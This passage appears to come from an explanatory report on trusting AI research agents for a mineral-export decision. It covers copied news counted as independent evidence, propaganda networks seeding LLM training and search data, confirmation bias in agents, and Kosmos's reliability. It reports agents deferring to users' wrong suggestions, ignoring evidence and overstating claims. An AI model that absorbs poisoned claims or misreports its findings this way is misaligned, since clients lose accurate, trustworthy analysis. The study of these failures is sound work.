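| Two independent reports | 2.5² = 6.25 | 41% |
| The five copies, wrongly counted as independent | 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 | 92% |

The two independent reports meet the manufacturer's 25 percent threshold for buying the stockpile, but the five articles do not. An agent that counts articles would be almost certain of the opposite.

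Copied reports add a little evidence if the newspapers check what they print. If each of the four later newspapers had a one in ten chance of catching and dropping a false release, the probability rises from 22 to 30 percent, which is still well below 41 percent but enough to change the decision. Doubts about independence lower the probability. If there is a 30 percent chance that the two supposedly independent reporters spoke to the same official, their reports bring the probability to only 29 percent.

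The source's interest matters too. If the ministry is as likely to issue the press release when it is bluffing as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 10 percent no matter how many newspapers print the release.

### How models count repetition

Newsrooms have long known about this problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that their two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications. Evidence is mixed on whether language models make the same distinction. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting claims and found that they preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact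 repetitions.

Exact repetition is easy to detect, however. MASX AI's check for overlapping text can also spot it, but could miss the shared source when five journalists each rewrite the same press release. To find that source, an agent has to trace where each article got its information.

Notes and summaries make claims harder to trace. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) warns that removing phrases such as "the regulator stated" can make a journalist appear to endorse someone else's explanation. An agent that shortens "the ministry said it will restrict exports" to "exports will be restricted" loses both the origin of the claim and the reason to doubt it. If the agent does this with five newspaper reports of the same statement, its notes look like five independent confirmations.

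An agent that knows two reports share an origin may not use that knowledge. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this in medicine, where models can recognise that several publications come from one clinical trial and still give them too much weight as separate evidence. This resembles the cases where models flagged documents and then believed them.

### Propaganda aimed at AI systems

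Some publishers of false material appear to write mainly for machines. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit suspected a strategy of flooding the web so that language models pick up the claims in training or in searches, which it called "LLM grooming".

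The first widely cited measurement was NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of 450 answers, debunked them in 48 percent and gave no clear response in the rest. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some of those chatbots don't cite sources, and others may have found the claims elsewhere.

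Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site, mostly while questioning or debunking the claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged.

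They also attributed the 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites to data voids, which are topics on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns mostly poor sources. All 34 came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The journalist's experiment quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* fits this explanation. The journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, a subject no other page covered, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours.

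Both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose or invent an event that nobody else will report. The distinction matters to the manufacturer mainly because it affects what would fix the problem. Blocking known propaganda sites would help against a flood from those sites, but it can't supply the missing reliable coverage.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18 percent of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian group. According to Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and another 31 percent used them without naming their origin.

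The two most recent tests produced very different results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots clearly debunked false claims by Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The first page of results from ordinary search engines left the claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers.

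### Why the figures differ

The studies asked different questions and counted different things:

| Study | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims, with a third of prompts written to elicit misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
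| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 17% |
| NPR, August 2026 | Recent false claims, in neutral and leading wording | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | about 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caution | 70–71% |

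The failure rate can change severalfold depending on what counts as a failure. Claude and Mistral each repeated the claim in 70 percent of their answers. Claude presented it as true in 28 percent of those answers and Mistral in 48 percent, or about 20 and 34 percent of all answers. Counting citations, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of answers, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). But an answer can cite a state outlet to refute it, or because the question is about that state's official position.

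The wording of a question also affects how often state-attributed sources appear in the answer. Maristany de las Casas found them in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent for biased questions and 24 percent for malicious ones. Language may have a similar effect. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. An agent that searches in the language of the mineral-exporting country can use local reporting, but its answers may also reflect more of the government's view.

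Differences in news coverage probably explain most of the gap between the two latest tests, though the tests also used different models and scoring rules. Clients rarely pay for reports on well-covered topics. The plans of a mining ministry in a country with few foreign correspondents are close to a data void, so the manufacturer should worry more about the 70 percent figure than the 25 percent one. The comparison is imperfect because GDI picked topics that Kremlin-aligned sites were already promoting, while it's possible that nobody is spreading false stories about the mineral.

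Its report also contains a good example of judging sources. Asked whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry. It said that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, in one answer, simply said yes. Claude had traced the reports to their common source, which is what the manufacturer needs done with its five newspaper articles.

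Blocking known sites helped less. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites almost disappeared from its search results, but its answers agreed with the false claim about as often as before. The test covered only 34 pairs of answers. One likely reason is that other sites carry the same claims. NewsGuard had already noted that the Pravda network mostly republishes material available elsewhere.

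### Propaganda in training data

An exclusion list can't remove what a model learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but they could be a large share of its pages on an obscure claim.

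To test whether such material reaches a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT. The model completed it almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

This is good evidence that one piece of propaganda entered one model's training data. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the result isn't evidence about that network. Pages in Common Crawl's archive also don't necessarily end up in the training data. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Even a model that can recite an article won't necessarily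 treat its claims as true when a client asks about them.

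## Does an agent test its hypotheses or look for support?

An agent can cite genuine sources accurately and still explain them wrongly. Suppose the agent concludes that the government wants to force foreign firms to build processing plants. Testing this against the rival explanation, that the government wants revenue, takes three things:

- A prediction on which the two differ. A government that wants plants should budget for power lines to the planned sites, and one that wants revenue probably won't.
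- A test that could fail. The agent has to look at the budget, because another speech in favour of plants would fit both explanations.
- A revised belief. If the money isn't in the budget, the agent should become less confident about the plants.

People often look for evidence that supports their guess and skip tests that could disprove it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples, which he marked yes or no. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" may propose 8-10-12 and get a yes. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so every triple that fits the guess gets a yes and the wrong guess survives. Proposing 1-2-3, which contradicts the guess, also gets a yes and so exposes the error. According to *Failing to Falsify*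 (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), the six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had made 1.79 contradicting tests for every one that fitted their guess, compared with 0.24 among the others.

A test that fits the guess can still be useful if the guess and a rival rule would give different answers. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers that go up by two", then 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a no, which shows the guess is wrong.

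### Ruling explanations out

Intelligence analysts have a method built on this idea, analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer set out for the CIA in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, then checks each item of evidence against every hypothesis. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses "diagnosticity" to mean how well an item separates the hypotheses, so an item that fits all of them has none. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the method as a guard against confirmation bias.

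For the mineral report, the matrix might look like this, where a dash means that the item has little bearing on the hypothesis:

| Evidence | Wants processing plants | Wants revenue | Wants leverage in a trade dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore exporters have needed licences since March. | fits | fits | fits |
| The ruling party has promised processing plants. | fits | – | – |
| The mining minister toured a foreign smelter. | fits | – | – |
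| The licence fee also applies to refined metal. | conflicts | fits | fits |
| Buyers from every country pay the same fee. | fits | fits | conflicts |

An agent that counts support would conclude that the government wants plants, because four items favour that explanation. Heuer's method points to revenue, which has only three items in favour but none against. That result depends mostly on the fee on refined metal, which would hurt the plants that the government supposedly wants. The agent should therefore check that item first, in case it comes from a misread decree or a false document. The method also discards some information, because a government that means to build plants is somewhat more likely to promise them, yet a count of conflicts gives the promise no weight.

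The choice of explanation can change the client's decision. Suppose the chance of new restrictions is 60 percent if the government wants plants and 10 percent under either rival explanation, because a ban would cut off the fees and use up the leverage. Buying the stockpile pays off if the chance of restrictions is above 25 percent. If the agent gives the plants hypothesis a probability of 50 percent, the chance of restrictions is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 percent, and the manufacturer should buy. If the agent lowers that probability to 20 percent after using the matrix, the chance of restrictions falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 percent, and the manufacturer should not buy.

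Models are good at the first step, thinking of plausible rival hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from sources such as company filings, accident investigations and research papers, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 models for explanations worth investigating. An automated judge, whose ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts, rated the proposals of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 above hypotheses drawn from the original documents. The researchers then gave the models 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including Heuer's. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, the best and worst models were about 360 points apart. The procedure may lower ratings partly by making models drop good hypotheses. Filling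 in Heuer's matrix therefore does not necessarily improve an agent's analysis.

### Choosing tests that could fail

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to 11 models, counting three Qwen models twice because they ran with and without a reasoning mode. Each game began with a triple that fitted the hidden rule and three other plausible rules. The model guessed the rule, proposed a triple, learned whether that triple fitted the hidden rule and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. Software turned each guess into code to check whether the triple the model then proposed fitted that guess.

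All 11 models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The share that didn't fit ranged from 12 percent for Qwen3-32B with reasoning to 42 percent for Qwen3-14B without it. The models found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games, and those that proposed more triples that didn't fit their guess generally did better. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 percent even though the share of such triples fell from 33 to 12 percent, so it helped in some other way.

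The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, which gives the model a reason to explore both. Average success rose from 42 to 56 percent among the six models that reasoned before answering. The other five models averaged 19 percent without either instruction, 25 percent with the instruction about opposites and 13 percent when they had to find two rules.

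Developers may also be able to train the habit into a model. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen models on transcripts produced under the instruction about opposites. The models then did better even when they weren't given the instruction, and some of the improvement carried over to a different puzzle about which objects switch on a machine.

Interpreting evidence seems to be a separate skill from choosing tests. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how models revise a belief when new information goes against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Qwen3-32B with reasoning showed almost no confirmation bias on one of the two reasoning types, although it chose the fewest contradicting tests in Wason's task.

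### Not found, not opened or not believed

In Wason's task, every test gets an immediate and truthful answer. A research agent has to find its answers in documents, and it can reach a wrong one because it never finds the counter-evidence, sees it in the search results but doesn't open it, or reads it and still draws the wrong conclusion. The client sees the same wrong answer in each case.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated these failures by building small collections of 19 to 29 invented documents. They labelled each document by the answer it supported and recorded which ones the agents saw and opened. In one experiment they asked each question plainly and then again with a wrong suggestion from the user, who added that they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how far each measure fell, in percentage points,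 when the question included the suggestion:

| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence found | Counter-evidence opened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Finding it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Finding it |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Opening it |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Using it |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Using it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Using it |

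Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because missing responses made the comparison unreliable.

The two GPT models rarely followed the suggestion once they had opened a document that contradicted it, but MiniMax still followed it in 45 percent of such runs. The GPT models' failure may be partly due to the test's keyword search, which returned documents containing the suggested name when an agent typed that name into its query. Deference to the user may also have contributed. When the agents had to state a hypothesis of their own before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A manufacturer that suspects a ban would probably do better not to mention it in the question.

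The order of the evidence mattered too. In another experiment, the first page of results always contained three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant. Moving the wrong one to the top raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers put the full text of all the relevant documents into the prompt, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. But the searching agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. In the example Xiao and Yu print, three documents supported the right answer and two the wrong one, so an agent that had read one of each had little reason to prefer either answer. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89 percent of its runs, which was arguably the best response. In the longer research tasks of Zhu and colleagues,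 a false document's rank hardly mattered, perhaps because those agents kept searching.

An agent can also get stuck on an early idea during a long run. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten fruitless steps along one line of search. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent after a neutral history of the same length. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 percentage points.

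Telling an agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed results. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but MiniMax's accuracy fell by 10.5 points even though it opened counter-evidence more often. A list of opposing sources in a report is therefore weak evidence that the agent took them into account.

### When the model already has an answer

The invented documents kept the models' own knowledge out of the test. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the data. Agents answered 18 questions about real cell data, and the researchers then removed the evidence for the right answer or edited the data to support a different one. Three Claude models averaged 95 percent on the original data and 83 percent with no data. The agent was right on the original data and responsive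 to both changes in only 41 percent of cases. In one run, the agent chose a gene even after noting that it was missing from the dataset.

The agents followed the reversed data 61 percent of the time. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so they probably weren't rejecting the data for contradicting established biology, as a careful scientist might. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could read the data, but they seem to have relied on what they already knew about the genes instead. For the mineral report, a similar precaution would be to remove the country's name before an agent weighs the evidence, although the agent might still recognize the country from the details.

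Earlier models had broader problems with testing claims and using evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 percent of the runs analysed for reasoning, made untested claims in 53 percent, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. A language model labelled the agents' steps, and some of the ignored evidence may have been unimportant. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists learn through training to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that agents don't do so reliably. It relies on the same study and adds no separate measurement.

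Newer models are better at discovering rules by experiment. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) gave agents up to 24 hours to experiment in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. They scored each agent on the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. An agent that reported three correct laws and two false ones would have scored the same as one that reported only the three correct laws, but a client who acted on the results would be much better off with the second agent.

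### Kosmos

The most direct evidence on long unattended analysis comes from Kosmos, a system made by Edison Scientific. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad question, and the system works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it carries out up to ten tasks, using one kind of agent to analyse data and another to read papers. It stores summaries of their results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either code or a paper.

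To measure accuracy, the makers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or their own search of the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This is a stricter test than citation support. The number of statements of each type follows from the published percentages:

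| Basis of the statement | Statements | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements, which interpret and combine findings, are the closest to what a strategic client pays for. There are only 19 of them, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. The gap between them and the other statements is probably real, though all the statements come from only three reports. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators noted that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

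Kosmos does test some of its hypotheses. In a study of ageing neurons, it checked whether related genes made up for the decline of one gene, found that nine of them had declined too, and moved to a different explanation. In a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice, it proposed that cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It ruled out the rival explanation, that cells were making new ones, because it found no strong correlation between the raw materials and the products. But the data contained only the amounts present at one moment, so this test couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would take measurements over time.

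### Three hypotheses against chance

In *When AI Does Science*, two outside researchers (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked Kosmos on a subject of their own, radiation biology. They compared each of three Kosmos hypotheses with a null model, a calculation of what chance alone would produce. They replaced the genes Kosmos had chosen with random genes, thousands of times, and counted how often the random ones did as well.

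- False: Kosmos proposed that the activity of DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly a cell's p53 genes respond to radiation. Across four cell lines the correlation was weak and negative, and 76 percent of random gene sets had one at least as strong.
- Uncertain: Kosmos proposed 12 genes that would predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. In 248 patients, they ranked the risk better than 98 percent of random sets did, but 37 percent of random sets had an effect at least as large.
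- Well supported: Kosmos proposed that a gene called CDO1 predicts part of the radiation response of breast cancer cells. The correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, which only 0.39 percent of random genes matched.

The hypothesis about breast cancer named a second gene, OGT, which did no better than many random genes. Of the four separate claims, one was supported, one was uncertain and two were unsupported.

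The most and least favorable verdicts are both less firm than they look. With only four cell lines, a perfect correlation in either direction turns up by chance one time in twelve, so the data could hardly have confirmed or refuted the hypothesis about DNA repair, and Kosmos should not have presented it as a finding. For CDO1, 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39 percent) fit as well. The match is impressive if Kosmos picked CDO1 for biological reasons and then tested it, but if Kosmos screened thousands of genes and reported a good one, it was almost certain to find such a match. The check also used the same data as Kosmos, and three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often the system is wrong.

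### A log of every change of belief

A record of what the agent tried before it reported CDO1 would settle part of that question. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, introduced in July, makes an agent keep such a record:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis, an observation it predicts and a probability that it is true.
2. After a test, the agent attaches the result and states a new probability with its reasons.
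3. If the result comes from a calculation or analysis, the software accepts the new probability only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
4. The agent may call a hypothesis supported only at 80 percent or above, and refuted only at 20 percent or below. It shelves hypotheses that it can't test further and says why.

The software never deletes an entry, so failed hypotheses stay visible. Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. On one question, the agent, using GPT-5.5, gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50 percent, then lowered it to 14 percent after testing. It then proposed a refined version, gave it a probability of 58 percent, and refuted that too.

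The log also lets a reviewer check the size of each step. In one entry, a result lowered a hypothesis from 35 to 16 percent. By Bayes' rule, the agent treated that result as about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. A reviewer can ask whether the result deserves that much weight. In the mineral report, a log might show that the agent raised its processing-plant hypothesis from 50 to 80 percent after a minister's speech. That step would be justified only if the speech were four times as probable from a government that wants plants as from one that doesn't.

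A complete log does not make the conclusion true, because the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 70 percent ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could mean that the agent judged well at the start or that it tested its favourites too gently. They also compared it with an agent that planned its work without the protocol and spent none of its steps on updating beliefs. But that agent had no log to write in, so the comparison shows only that it didn't state its beliefs unprompted. It may still have changed them. They did not compare how often the two agents' conclusions were right. A log also can't include a rival hypothesis that the agent never thought of. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding an independent auditor agent, though *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes confirmation bias in agents that act as judges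 too.

### Strategic hypotheses that allow a test

Kosmos and the crystal agent could run a new calculation whenever they had an idea. A strategic analyst can't experiment on a government, but some hypotheses still have consequences that an agent can check before the event:

| Hypothesis | What an agent can check now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry is preparing a ban. | Draft decrees, customs training, purchases by the state stockpile | It may hide its preparations or stage them as a bluff. |
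| The country tightens export rules in election years. | Its record in election years and other years | The next government may act differently. |
| The government wants processing plants. | Fees, exemptions and the budget | It may have several motives at once. |
| A European tariff would trigger a ban. | Similar disputes in the past | Nobody has imposed the tariff yet. |
| The president will choose a ban in the autumn. | Very little | The president may not have decided. |

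Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only when the agent would probably have found that evidence if the hypothesis were true. For example, failing to find a draft decree means little if the country never publishes drafts.

Claims about past behaviour allow the kind of check that Nusrat and Nusrat used. Suppose the country tightened its export rules in three of the last four election years, and in six of the last ten years overall. Four of those ten years picked at random would include at least three tightening years 45 percent of the time, so the apparent pattern may have nothing to do with elections.

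There may be no test that separates rival hypotheses about motives or undecided choices in time. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, warns that assumptions about another country's national interest are especially critical, and advises analysts to state them and work out how far the conclusion depends on them. With the figures used above, the chance of restrictions is 10 percent plus half the probability that the government wants plants, so it reaches the 25 percent threshold when that probability is 30 percent. The manufacturer then only needs to decide whether the plants hypothesis is more or less than 30 percent likely, without knowing the real motive, and it can see which new evidence would change the answer.

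## Do conclusions hold up over repeated and longer runs?

The manufacturer normally sees only one run, so it can't tell whether a second would have given the opposite advice.

Runs differ mainly because a language model picks each word partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but small differences remain, partly because rounding in the calculations varies with the load on the server. An agent can magnify these differences, since one changed word in a search query may bring up a different page, which may change the steps that follow.

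### The same task five times

The most thorough measurements come from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average isn't enough to certify a system. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures:

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
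|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs turn out alike? | Success or failure, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with small disturbances? | Failing tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Broken rules, severity of the harm |

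The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

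The measure closest to the manufacturer's problem is outcome consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². With five runs, only three scores are possible:

| Successes out of five | Score | Pairs of runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 | 40% |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents. These scores mean that two runs of the same agent had the same outcome on roughly 72 to 92 percent of tasks. The most accurate agent solved 80 percent of the tasks and scored 0.85, so two of its runs had different outcomes on about 9 percent of tasks. An early preprint reported lower scores because a mistake in its formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all have the same outcome.

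A client would probably see more disagreement than these figures suggest. The score records only success and failure, so two runs that give different wrong answers count as consistent. For example, if the ministry's motive is leverage in a trade dispute, a run that says it wants processing plants and a run that says it wants revenue would count as consistent. An agent can also score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 17 percent of its tasks and still scored 0.80 for consistency.

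The wording of the request also matters. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task. Agents' accuracy on the paraphrases ranged from 76 to 96 percent of their accuracy on the original wording. Most agents handled tool failures better than rephrased instructions.

The study's main finding is that reliability has improved far less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models in the study, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

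The comparison between the two trends is rough. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already close to the maximum on robustness to failing tools, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also tested only one agent design per benchmark and have not yet tested the GPT-6 models. But the consistency scores don't depend on the comparison, and they are too low for a client who sees a single run. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable without that review.

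### Easy questions, right every time

Newer models make few errors on any one simple question, but they are less reliable when they must be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent on this stricter measure (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

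The drop is close to what independent errors would produce. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). So the strict score mostly reflects a small error rate compounding over repeated answers, rather than a separate weakness.

The 3 percent error rate probably doesn't apply to the mineral report. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some model had already failed it, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from reading images, a problem that matters less for an agent reading decrees than for one reading charts. But each question took a single answer without tools, while a research run involves dozens or hundreds of such steps.

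### How small errors add up

If every step in a run has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. With a success rate of 99 percent and 100 steps, that gives

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that almost never fails at a single step would still fail at most long tasks. If it succeeds at 99.9 percent of steps, its chance of completing a long task rises to 90 percent.

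A study of investment memos provides real data to compare with this formula. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four agents write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, then checked 77,272 financial claims in them against official filings. The filings contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 percent of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The errors involved the wrong period, unit, context or concept, such as a quarterly figure in place of an annual one.

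The average memo had about 54 claims. At that length, the formula predicts at least one error in 47 to 62 percent of memos, clearly more than the four in ten that Luo and colleagues found, probably because some memos contained several errors and the memos differed in length. Assuming that errors are independent is therefore too pessimistic here, but four in ten is still a high rate for a client who reads each memo as a whole.

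The formula misleads more seriously when agents notice and repair their errors. If an agent makes an error at a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired error is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of no remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 90% |

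An agent that fixes nine in ten of its errors is left with as few as an agent that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. Some errors also don't need fixing, such as a search that finds nothing and only wastes time.

An agent is more likely to repair an error when something reveals it. When a program crashes, the agent learns that it has made a mistake, and usually where. If it misreads the scope of an export decree, it gets no such signal and runs its next search as if the reading were right. An agent's success rate on software tasks may therefore depend on many repairs that it couldn't make in a strategic analysis.

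### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well agents handle longer tasks is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

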